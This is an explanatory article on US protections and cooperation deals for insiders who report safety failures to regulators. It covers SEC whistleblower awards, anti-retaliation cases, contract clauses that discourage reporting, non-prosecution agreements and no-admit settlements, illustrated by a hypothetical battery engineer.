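# Cooperation agreements and protections for insiders who disclose safety failures to regulators

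## What an insider risks and what a regulator can offer

Regulators read filings, inspect sites and test products, but when managers conceal a fault, a regulator may learn of it only from an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who knows of the failure through their work. An insider who reports suspected misconduct or danger is a whistleblower, although each law sets its own conditions for who counts. Whistleblowers can lose their careers, large sums of money and, if they took part in the misconduct, their liberty. Governments have tried to encourage reporting by protecting whistleblowers, paying them, and treating those who share the blame more leniently. Most experience with these measures comes from the United States, in securities, antitrust, medicines, cars and aviation. AI is a newer area, and a federal bill to protect AI company staff from retaliation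 was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### From the first complaint to the witness stand

A hypothetical engineer works at a listed company that makes battery packs. Her tests show that the packs can catch fire during fast charging, and her superiors have kept the results from customers, investors and the regulator.

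She starts by telling her manager. That breaches no contract, but it exposes her to retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other harm that an employer inflicts because someone reported. If she is dismissed, she may also lose shares that vest over several years. Anti-retaliation law typically lets her claim reinstatement or money such as back pay afterwards, but a court can't make other firms consider hiring her. Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar who models whistleblowing, points out in Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated* that employers still dismiss whistleblowers, and industries informally blacklist them, despite the legal prohibitions.

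If an insider's manager ignores a safety problem and she takes copies of the test data to a lawyer, the company can threaten to sue her under trade-secret law. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2018) frees individuals from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Grimes) describes a court applying the provision to a dismissed manager who had passed company secrets to her attorney. The immunity does not cover giving the data to a newspaper, and its wording covers trade-secret claims but not claims for breach of contract.

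Her contracts are another risk, because she has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids her to share confidential information, and perhaps a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company even with public facts. Some regulators limit such terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation, and Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* notes that the ban covers even a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A regulator can also promise to keep her name secret. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes a statutory duty, with exceptions, not to disclose anything that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity. Finally, a regulator can offer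 her an award, usually a share of the penalties it collects.

If the investigators take up the case and want to question her, her lawyer will ask for a proffer before she answers freely. This is a preliminary interview in which she shows what she knows, under limited promises about how the authority may use her words. When the SEC formalised the practice in 2010, its version protected statements made on specified dates from use in later proceedings, as Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *SEC Announces Measures To Encourage Cooperation And Names Specialized Unit Chiefs* explains.

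If the proffer goes well, a cooperation agreement may follow. Law Journal Newsletters' *SEC Cooperation Initiative* (2010) sets out the SEC's terms. The cooperator agrees to give substantial assistance, cooperate truthfully and waive the time limit for bringing a case against them. In return, the enforcement staff recommend that the Commission give credit for the help. The commissioners can reject that recommendation, so the cooperator gives up a defence without any guarantee of credit.

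A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) protects her more, because the authority promises not to bring charges at all if she meets its conditions, but it is harder to get. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the SEC's revised enforcement manual reserves NPAs for "exceptional" circumstances, whereas the earlier test was "limited and appropriate". The SEC brings only civil cases, so criminal prosecutors could still charge her even if she has an NPA with the SEC.

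At a criminal trial she would testify under oath, and knowingly lying about a material fact would be perjury. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets her refuse to give truthful answers that could incriminate her. Prosecutors can overcome the refusal with transactional or use immunity, neither of which covers perjury. The Justice Department's *Transactional Immunity Distinguished* defines transactional immunity as protection from prosecution for the offence itself. Use immunity stops the government only from using her testimony and, under federal law, any evidence it leads to, so she could still be charged on other evidence. Under the Justice Department's *Witness Immunity* policy, such a prosecution needs the Attorney General's written authorisation and an account of how the government will prove that its evidence meets the constitutional test.

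The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* warns prosecutors that an informant's identity becomes a matter of public record once they testify at trial.

The case may never get that far, because companies often settle. A settlement can contain a non-admission clause, under which the settling party concedes no fault or liability. Individuals use these clauses too. In an example from the SEC's *Benefits of Cooperation With the Division of Enforcement*, a person involved in a crypto offering accepted an order "without admitting or denying" its findings. That wording is useful to someone who expects private lawsuits later. In criminal cases, by contrast, the Justice Department strongly encourages prosecutors to make plea deals only with defendants who will admit the facts and their own part in them, so that nobody pleads guilty and then proclaims innocence.

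### Bystanders and participants

The tools the engineer needs depend on what she did. If she only ran the tests and saw others bury them, she is a bystander. She needs protection from her employer but not leniency, which is reduced or waived punishment for a wrongdoer who reports. If she signed a certificate that left out the fires, she is a participant, an insider who took part in the conduct and may be liable for it. She needs both protection and leniency.

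Prosecutors make the same distinction. The Justice Department's rules on non-prosecution agreements apply only to a person it might otherwise prosecute, so its lawyers need not consult them for someone they reasonably see as only a potential witness. The engineer may not know which she is. If she signed one certificate on a manager's orders, prosecutors might disagree about whether she committed a crime or was acting under pressure, and she would have to disclose the signature before finding out how they would treat her.

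A law that protected only blameless insiders would lose a good deal of evidence. Fraud is secretive, and Depoorter and De Mot (2004) observe in *Whistle Blowing* that the best witnesses have often taken part in it, which is why authorities often need to offer immunity and rewards to learn what they know. But every concession to a participant reduces an offender's punishment, and it may also make the witness less credible. Jurors tend to believe someone who has already pleaded guilty, or whom a court has compelled to testify, more readily than someone who seems to be getting off "scot free". For both reasons, the Justice Department treats a non-prosecution agreement as a last resort. It prefers to convict the participant first, accept a plea to lesser charges, or compel testimony under use immunity.

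When prosecutors agree to an NPA, they prefer a narrow one that promises only not to prosecute the witness on the basis of what she tells them. This gives her a reason to disclose everything, since they cannot use what she discloses against her. However, the agreement is a contract with federal prosecutors and does not bind the states, as the Justice Department's *Informal Immunity Distinguished From Formal Immunity* explains.

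Taking part in the misconduct can also reduce a whistleblower's award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records four awards that the Commission reduced that fiscal year because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

### A rule for the decision

The engineer's choice comes down to a rough inequality. She reports if

p × A + V > r × R + c × C + q × Q

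Here p is the chance of an award and A is its size. V is the money value she puts on stopping the harm, reduced to account for the chance that nobody acts on her report. The other side has three expected losses, each a probability times the size of the loss: retaliation (r × R), contract penalties and trade-secret claims (c × C), and her own punishment (q × Q). For a bystander, the last is close to zero.

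The figures below are invented.

| Term | No help | With help | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected award | 5% × $2m = $100,000 | $100,000 | Size and certainty of awards |
| Value of stopping the harm | $150,000 | $150,000 | A regulator known to act on reports |
| Retaliation | 50% × $600,000 = $300,000 | 25% × $600,000 = $150,000 | Confidentiality lowers the chance; anti-retaliation law lowers the cost, and perhaps the chance |
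| Contract and trade-secret claims | 20% × $400,000 = $80,000 | 5% × $400,000 = $20,000 | Limits on NDAs; trade-secret immunity |
| Own punishment (participant only) | 10% × $1m = $100,000 | 2% × $1m = $20,000 | Cooperation agreement, NPA, immunity |

Without help, a bystander who would gain $250,000 and lose $380,000 by reporting stays silent. Confidentiality and limits on nondisclosure agreements reduce her losses to $170,000, so she reports. A participant who gets the same help but no promise about her own liability would still lose $270,000, so she stays silent. Adding a non-prosecution agreement reduces her losses to $190,000, and she reports.

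The regulator could instead leave the insiders' losses unchanged and offer a larger award. The bystander's expected award would then have to exceed $230,000, which at a 5 percent chance of payment requires an award above $4.6 million. The participant would need an award above $6.6 million. Raising the chance of payment from 5 percent to just over 11.5 percent would do as much for the bystander as more than doubling the award.

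Even a 5 percent chance of an award is generous for an average tip. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, made awards to 48 people and refused 275. Cases take years, so those decisions concern earlier tips. A documented report from an engineer should do better than most, but its chance of an award is still small. The rule also treats salary lost this year as interchangeable with a possible award several years from now, which few people with a mortgage would do. But V can be large enough on its own to make someone report. A bystander who values preventing the fires at $400,000 would report even with no award and no protection.

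Economists have modelled this calculation in more detail. Givati's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017) asks what reward deters lawbreaking most cheaply, and finds that it should rise with the whistleblower's personal losses from reporting and with the chance that a true report fails. On this reasoning, a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, because the younger one has more future earnings to lose. But in Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the optimal reward sometimes rises and sometimes falls as personal losses increase. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, note that protection is always incomplete because courts cannot observe every form of retaliation. In their model, nobody reports if the reward is below some minimum.

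Employers also respond to awards. In *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot and Mungan (2024) model companies that choose staff partly for being unlikely to report, even though this lowers productivity. Such a company has no need to retaliate, because it has avoided hiring people who would report.

### When more reports do not help

Large awards make false reports more tempting. Courts can respond by demanding stronger proof from paid witnesses, but Buccirossi and colleagues show that the standard can be too strict or too lax. If it is too strict, true reports fail, employees stop making them, and the company can break the law without fear of punishment. If it is too lax, employees report guilty and innocent companies alike, and a company that expects to be accused anyway gains nothing by obeying the law. They recommend pairing large rewards with heavy penalties for knowingly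 false reports. In their model, only making courts more accurate helps without a trade-off, and that is expensive.

The volume of tips is a separate problem from their honesty. The SEC received 12,322 tips in fiscal 2022 and 24,980 in fiscal 2024, but Mondaq reports that two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips and nearly 7,000 of the 18,354 in 2023. Without them, the total fell slightly over the period. More tips also do not necessarily lead to more cases. National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) puts tips at about 18,000 in fiscal 2023 and 26,000 in fiscal 2026, while enforcement actions fell from 784 to 348. The SEC's leadership presents the smaller caseload as deliberate, so the fall does not prove that tips overwhelmed the staff, but it suggests that the number of tips was not what limited enforcement.

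The share of reports worth pursuing is a better measure than the total number. The Justice Department's Criminal Division received over 300 tips in four months of 2025 and judged that almost 40 percent merited further investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The Division produced that figure itself, and meriting further investigation is a low standard.

Sorting complaints is getting harder. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, describes people using AI to search public data for possible fraud against the government and filing large numbers of complaints, some of them potentially false. These people need no inside knowledge, but their complaints take up investigators' time that could go to the engineer's. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, find that routinely pursuing complaints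 is not in general the best policy, even when it costs nothing.

Some reports that reach the regulator would have done more good inside the company. A manager can halt a production line the same day, while a regulator needs evidence first, and batteries keep burning while the engineer collects it. In *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Iwasaki analyzes how the size of the reward affects internal complaints. If the reward is small, the threat to report externally isn't credible, so managers ignore complaints and employees don't make them. A moderate reward makes the threat credible, so an internal complaint can stop the misconduct early. A very large reward tempts employees to say nothing at work, because they get no award if the problem is fixed early.

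Most whistleblowers seem to try their employer first. Iwasaki cites a survey in which 96 of 107 employees who had sued on the government's behalf had first complained internally. Iwasaki also cites an SEC figure that about 83 percent of current and former employees who won awards had raised their concerns internally or had supervisors who already knew. Both figures cover only people who eventually took their complaints outside, so they leave out employees whose managers fixed the problem and those who never told anyone.

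Iwasaki also assumes that the compliance department is honest and independent. Buccirossi and colleagues drop that assumption and conclude that no reward programme should require employees to report internally first, because when top managers are involved in the wrongdoing, they learn from an internal complaint whom to pay off. The battery engineer's choice depends on who hid the test results. If a middle manager did, the compliance department may be the fastest way to get the packs off the market, but if the chief executive did, going there first warns the people with the most reason to silence her.

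## Securities law: awards for tips and a ban on silencing clauses

Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme pays for information about violations of securities law, so a safety hazard alone doesn't qualify. The battery engineer could qualify because her employer is a listed company that hid the fires from its investors. If the company had fully disclosed the fires to investors and kept selling the packs, the SEC would probably have no case and no award to pay her.

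### How the SEC works out an award

The SEC pays when someone voluntarily gives it original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions above $1 million. A tip is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC or certain other authorities ask the person about the same subject. It is original only if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so an outsider who spots fraud in public filings can qualify. It leads to the action only if the enforcement staff receive and use it, so an engineer whose tip is entirely correct can still get nothing if investigators built the case from other evidence.

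She can file anonymously if a lawyer submits the tip for her, though she must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her. She can also report to her company first. If she takes the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as though it had arrived on the day she told the company, so a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime can't get ahead of her. The SEC may also raise her award percentage for having used the internal system. Iwasaki's model predicts that a large reward leads employees to say nothing at work, and both provisions work against that temptation.

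The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects, plus a share of what other authorities collect in related cases. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. The SEC can award less if they gave only limited help.

If the battery company pays $12 million, the engineer would normally receive 30 percent, or $3.6 million, because that is under the $5 million limit. If the company pays $40 million, the maximum award is $12 million, so the presumption no longer applies and the SEC can choose any figure from $4 million to $12 million. The presumption stops applying once collected sanctions exceed about $16.7 million. Just below that point she could expect nearly $5 million, while in a $20 million case she might get as little as $2 million. The SEC may not cut the percentage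 merely because the award looks too large, but it can consider how significant her information was, how much she helped and how long she waited. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably.

The percentage applies to money the SEC collects, so an award can pay nothing. One whistleblower in fiscal 2025 explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified key witnesses and helped the staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not collected any money by the time of the final order. The SEC pays awards from a fund financed by sanctions against violators. The fund held about $319 million at the end of that year.

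### What a participant gets

The programme offers no amnesty, so the SEC can pay a whistleblower for information and also sanction them for their part in the misconduct.

Money that the whistleblower must pay does not count towards the $1 million threshold or the sum from which the SEC calculates the award. The same applies to sanctions against a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct that the whistleblower directed, planned or initiated. Without this exclusion, the organiser of a fraud could collect a percentage of the penalty for it.

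If the engineer signed a false certificate, the SEC might fine her $200,000 and the company $12 million. Her award would be based only on the company's $12 million. She would lose the presumption of 30 percent because of her culpability, so she could receive between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. If the company paid only $900,000, the sanctions would total $1.1 million, but her fine would not count toward the threshold, so she would get nothing. If she had planned the concealment herself, the company's payment would not count either. A criminal conviction related to the case would disqualify her.

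In the earlier inequality, the programme raises the expected award but does not reduce the participant's own expected punishment. To reduce that, she has to negotiate a cooperation agreement separately, and the SEC may count the time her lawyer spends negotiating as delay.

### Contracts that discourage reporting

An award is little use to someone who believes her contract forbids her to claim it. Since August 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has addressed this problem by prohibiting actions that impede contact with the agency's staff. Whistleblowers relied on the rule in their 2024 complaint to the SEC about staff contracts at OpenAI, the AI developer.

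In 2015, the SEC brought its first case over restrictive contract language, against KBR, an engineering company in Houston. When KBR investigated complaints internally, it had witnesses sign a form before their interviews. The form, which the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) reproduces, forbade them to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department" and warned that they could lose their jobs. The SEC knew of no employee whom the form had silenced, and KBR had never tried to enforce it. The SEC still fined KBR $130,000, reasoning that an employee who needs permission from the company's lawyers may never ask for it. KBR rewrote the form to say that staff may report to any government agency without telling the company, and agreed to try to contact the employees in the United States who had signed the old one.

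D. E. Shaw, an investment firm that mainly advises hedge funds, used employment agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information to outsiders without permission. The agreements defined confidential information to include anything that could be "deleterious" to the firm, which would cover evidence of fraud. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to sign a release stating that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. An employee who had already gone to the SEC therefore had to lie or give up the money, and giving it up would hint that she had reported.

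The firm tried to fix the problem in 2017 by emailing all staff that no agreement stopped them from talking to regulators and by updating its internal policies. However, it left the employment agreement unchanged until 2019 and the release until 2023, after the SEC had begun investigating. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) records a $10 million penalty and reports that the contract terms at first discouraged one former employee from contacting SEC staff. The SEC also noted that the people who had to sign releases, such as managing directors, generally had more access to confidential information.

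The third case extended the rule to customers. J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients to sign a release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to the trade publication PLANADVISER, 362 clients signed, for sums of up to $165,000. The release required them to keep the settlement and all information about the account confidential. An exception quoted in the SEC's order let them respond to "any inquiry" from the SEC or another authority, but the release did not let them contact the SEC first. The SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024) announced the penalty, which was then the largest for a case based on this rule alone, according to Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024). The firm had reported several of the disputes to FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, but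 the SEC found that this did not make up for the restriction.

In May 2026 the SEC addressed a clause that removed departing employees' financial incentive to report misconduct. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, let them file charges with agencies and join investigations, but made them waive "the right to receive any award" that might result, as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). According to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026), about 148 senior executives and employees in finance, legal and other departments signed to receive severance.

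| Company | Who signed | What the clause did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | Required the legal department's permission to discuss the interview | $130,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | New staff, and about 400 leavers | Barred disclosure to outsiders; made leavers declare they had filed no complaints | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | 362 retail clients | Allowed answers to the SEC but not voluntary contact | $18 million |
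| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 leavers | Waived whistleblower awards | $148,000 |

J.P. Morgan paid a penalty of almost $50,000 for each client who signed. Foot Locker paid $1,000 per agreement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). A large company could regard $1,000 as a minor cost of keeping a senior employee from the SEC. Still, the Foot Locker order was the first of its kind under Paul Atkins, the current SEC chair, and Regulatory Oversight reads it as a sign that the Commission will keep enforcing the rule.

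All four companies settled, so the orders show what the SEC will pursue but not how a court would read the rule. The SEC can act on a clause's wording alone, which is an advantage because it would rarely find an employee who had been silenced and so had never contacted it. But orders based on wording can't show how many reports the clauses prevented. The D. E. Shaw order mentions only one person who was discouraged, and that person eventually talked to SEC staff.

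The rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations. It would not help the engineer if her NDA stopped her from taking the test data to a journalist, or to a product safety agency that has no similar rule. KBR chose to mention every government agency in its new form, which is more than the rule requires.

### What the law does after a dismissal

Two federal laws protect different groups of people from retaliation for reporting securities violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they have told only a supervisor. They must first complain to the Labor Department, and they can win reinstatement and back pay. Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower go straight to federal court, doubles the back pay, and allows much more time to file.

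In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the more generous law, Dodd-Frank, protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers, but the company dismissed him before he told the SEC anything. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, so Somers did not qualify.

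The ruling complicates the advice that the engineer try the company first. The 120-day rule preserves her claim to an award while she waits for her manager to act, but if the manager dismisses her in the first week, she has only Sarbanes-Oxley to rely on. A cautious lawyer would tell her to file with the SEC before she speaks to anyone at work, or on the same day. The managers could still fix the batteries quickly.

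Under Sarbanes-Oxley she would have to prove that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer could then escape liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts disagreed over what "contributing factor" requires in the case of Trevor Murray, a bond strategist at the bank UBS. He said that leaders of the trading desk had pressed him to slant his research, and that the bank dismissed him for reporting it. A jury agreed, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because he had not been required to show that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. According to the ABA Banking Journal, that decision put the Second Circuit at odds with two other appeals courts. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it, ruling that an employee need not prove that the employer bore them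 ill will.

This helps whistleblowers, because managers seldom write down their motives. But the Supreme Court left open a second objection from UBS. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. When the case went back to the Second Circuit, a divided panel found that definition too loose. Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025) reports that the majority required the whistleblowing to actually help cause the dismissal. UBS did not have to pay the $903,300 jury award or the $1.77 million in legal bills. Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again, but it declined in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*.

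Suppose the battery company was already planning to close the engineer's laboratory when she complained. Under the trial judge's wording, a jury could side with her because complaints tend to make managers dismiss people. Under the Second Circuit's reading, the jury must find that her complaint played some part in her own dismissal. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) defends the stricter reading with the Supreme Court's phrase that a contributing factor has "a share in bringing about" the employer's action. The stricter test is easier to defend as a matter of language, but it is harder on employees because employers hold most of the evidence about why a manager dismissed one person rather than another. The dispute also matters outside finance, since Congress has used the same two-step test in whistleblower laws for several other industries.

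### The programme in fiscal 2026

The SEC paid awards to more people in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, than in either of the previous two years, while bringing fewer cases.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Awards | People paid | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 25,000 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 | 348 |

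The SEC published its annual whistleblower report on November 16. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, finds it thin on detail and thinks the agency is still being "stingy", although she sees continued strong support for the programme. Her firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in larger awards, but the longer record partly backs her view, since awards came to around $600 million in fiscal 2023, according to National Law Review.

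A few large cases make the annual totals swing. The SEC rejected all 24 claims in the first three months of the fiscal year, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Then in April a single whistleblower won more than $50 million for information about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). That award makes up about a third of the year's total. The other 64 people received about $1.7 million each on average, against $1.25 million in 2025. The typical award therefore grew, but by much less than the total, which rose from $60 million to $158 million.

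Awards come years after enforcement actions, and the monetary relief from those actions is falling. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts monetary relief at $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. The year before, it was $2.7 billion, even after the SEC excluded an unusually large Ponzi scheme judgment and money that offenders had paid elsewhere. If every 2026 case involved a whistleblower, the SEC collected every dollar and each award reached the full 30 percent, awards from those cases would total less than $330 million, excluding related actions by other authorities. Most cases have no whistleblower, so the actual total will be far lower.

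The mix of cases has also changed. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) cites Cornerstone Research's finding that public companies and their subsidiaries were the targets of less than 7 percent of the year's 235 stand-alone actions (at most 16 cases), the lowest share since at least fiscal 2013. The SEC's leadership wants to concentrate on fraud against small investors and on charging individuals, and Atkins has said that case counts and penalties are not the most telling measures of its work. The SEC returned about $731 million to harmed investors in 2026, almost three times as much as in 2025. But an engineer at a listed manufacturer may reasonably conclude that her kind of case has become rarer, and that p in her inequality has shrunk even as the number of award winners has grown.

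### What the number of tips leaves out

The number of tips hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't show that people were about as willing to report as before, because a few people can send a large share of the tips. Two people sent more than half of the 2024 tips and about 12,000 of the 27,000 in fiscal 2025. Without them, tips rose by more than a third between 2024 and 2025, from under 11,000 to about 15,000, while the published totals rose by less than a tenth.

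Even the corrected count includes tips from outsiders as well as insiders. The SEC's report for fiscal 2025 breaks tips down by country and subject but does not give the number that came from employees. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent investment offerings, which investors and other outsiders can often notice. Only 11 percent concerned corporate disclosures and finances, the category where the engineer's report would belong. The whistleblowers chose these categories themselves. Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say AI is now causing a surge of tips. The SEC's total for 2026 shows no surge, but AI-written tips could have increased while others decreased.

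A change in the number of tips is also ambiguous. Tips may fall because the programme is working and awards have frightened companies into obeying the law, leaving employees less to report, or because it is failing and companies have drafted more effective silencing clauses. The SEC sees only the people who write to it, while the programme's most important effects may be on companies that decided not to commit fraud and employees who decided not to report.

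## Non-admission clauses and sworn testimony in SEC settlements

The SEC's award programme offers no amnesty, so if the battery engineer signed a false certificate, she has to negotiate her own liability with the enforcement staff. She will want a settlement in which she admits nothing, because an admission could harm her more than the SEC's fine. But the SEC will want her to testify against the company, and under oath she must tell the truth about her own part in the concealment.

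### What the SEC can offer a participant

The SEC introduced cooperation agreements, deferred prosecution agreements and non-prosecution agreements to its enforcement work in January 2010, as the law firm Pillsbury reported at the time.

Negotiations usually start with a proffer, which gives an insider only partial protection. Under the standard terms in *Fostering Cooperation*, an older chapter of the SEC's enforcement manual, the staff may use what she tells them to find other evidence against her. For example, if she mentions a colleague who kept copies of the test data, the staff can obtain the copies and use them against her. They may also quote her if she later testifies or argues inconsistently, and they can pass her statements to prosecutors in a case about perjury, false statements or obstruction. In other cases, according to the law firm Cadwalader, the SEC generally shares her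 statements only with agencies that accept the same terms. If criminal prosecutors attend the meeting, she needs a separate promise from the SEC, because the prosecutors' promise does not bind the SEC.

The SEC revised its manual in February 2026. The law firm Akin Gump's comparison of the old and new texts shows what can follow a proffer.

| Tool | What she gets | What she gives | Remaining risk |
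|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation agreement | The staff recommend credit | Documents, interviews and trial testimony | The Commission can reject the recommendation |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | No SEC action if she keeps the terms, for up to five years | Cooperation, and usually an admission or a promise not to contest the facts | If she breaks the terms, the SEC can use her admissions to seek judgment without a trial |
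| Non-prosecution agreement | No SEC action, with no trial period | Cooperation, and generally an admission or a promise not to contest the facts | Criminal charges and private suits |
| Immunity order or letter | Prosecutors cannot use her testimony, or what it leads to, against her | Testimony she could otherwise refuse to give | The SEC can still use the testimony against her |

The gap in immunity matters to anyone facing both a criminal and a civil case. If an engineer describes the certificate under an immunity order, the SEC could quote her in a civil action against her.

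The more lenient the agreement, the more a person tends to have to concede. In the older chapter, the staff could attach to a cooperation agreement a recommended settlement in which the person would neither admit nor deny the violations. Someone who wants the SEC to bring no case at all generally has to admit the facts or agree not to contest them. The SEC also normally publishes deferred and non-prosecution agreements on its website.

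Few individuals get the most lenient terms. The SEC lists deferred prosecution agreements with seven individuals, including a company director in a case over misleading statements about a technology company's main product. It lists only one non-prosecution agreement with an individual, for "early, extraordinary, and unconditional cooperation" in an insider trading case. The 2026 manual rules out non-prosecution agreements in virtually all cases for people who have broken securities law before.

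The SEC uses a policy statement on individuals, also from January 2010, to decide how much credit to give. The codified text (SEC, 2014) lists four considerations: the help the person gave, the importance of the case, the public interest in holding them accountable, and their personal and professional profile.

The engineer does better if she was the first to report and reported before she knew of any investigation. She also does better if the violations are serious or continuing. The policy considers danger to "investors or others", so the fires count in her favor, even though a safety hazard alone wouldn't qualify her for an award. She does worse if she knew the certificate was false, though it helps if she tried to stop the concealment by going to the board or the auditors. An executive or an accountant might do worse than an engineer, because the SEC considers how far a person's job would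 let them break securities law again.

When the SEC decides how much credit to give a cooperating insider, it considers whether she has accepted responsibility, which is harder to show in a settlement where she admits nothing. She may have to show it in other ways, such as giving a candid proffer or repaying a bonus. The SEC's policy statement on cooperation by individuals creates no enforceable rights, so her lawyer can cite its factors but can't sue if the SEC ignores them.

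Kamal (2026), in *Updates To The SEC Enforcement Manual And Incentives For Individual Cooperation*, observes that the revised manual covers credit for companies much more fully than credit for individuals. She suggests offering individuals shorter suspensions from the industry, smaller fines and a more lenient calculation of the profits they must hand back. Her firm advises such individuals, so it has an interest in better terms, but she is right about the manual, whose main change to individual cooperation agreements is an extra approval from a committee inside the enforcement division.

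### What an admission would cost her

Most defendants who settle "without admitting or denying" the allegations do so mainly to protect themselves in private suits. Investors who lost money on the battery company's shares might sue the engineer, and if she had admitted that she knew about the fires, they could show the jury her statement instead of having to prove her knowledge some other way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that investors sue a defendant who is settling with the SEC for $1 million. If they have a 10 percent chance of winning without an admission and a 50 percent chance with one, the admission raises her expected loss from $100,000 to $500,000. She should then refuse an offer to waive a $200,000 fine in exchange for an admission.

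If the company's liability policy covers her, it probably excludes deliberate fraud once a court has established it. Depending on the wording, an admission may also let the insurer stop paying her lawyers or demand its money back.

An admission can also put someone's licence at risk. After the hedge fund manager Philip Falcone admitted wrongdoing in an SEC case, New York's financial regulator soon used the admission to bar him for seven years from running any insurer licensed in the state, according to Buckley's *SEC Cooperation Is Still More Art Than Science*. Accountants, brokers and licensed engineers also answer to bodies that can act on an admission.

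The worst risk is criminal. Prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a signed admission would give them part of the proof.

These costs explain why defendants want the clause, but they don't give the public a reason to accept it. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement between the SEC and Citigroup because Citigroup had admitted nothing. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2014. By then the SEC had partly adopted the critics' position. Goodwin's *SEC Ends Long-Standing No-Admit/No-Deny Policy* recounts that in 2012 the SEC stopped using the neither-admit-nor-deny wording for defendants who had already admitted the conduct in a parallel criminal case. In 2013 it announced that it would require admissions in some other cases, such as those where many investors lost money or the conduct was egregious.

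### The no-deny rule, 1972 to 2026

For more than fifty years, a defendant who settled with the SEC without admitting the allegations had to promise not to deny them. The SEC adopted this policy in 1972 as Rule 202.5(e). It feared that if defendants could accept a penalty and then deny the allegations, the public would think it had punished people for things they had not done. The rule treated a refusal to admit the allegations as a denial unless the defendant stated that they neither admitted nor denied them.

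The clauses the SEC drafted under the rule went further. Peirce's *Unsettling Silence* (2024) quotes the standard wording, which banned direct and indirect denials and any statement "creating the impression that the complaint is without factual basis". Defendants also could not let anyone else make such a statement for them, and they had to withdraw court papers in which they denied the allegations. If a defendant broke the promise, the SEC could ask a court to cancel the settlement and reopen the case.

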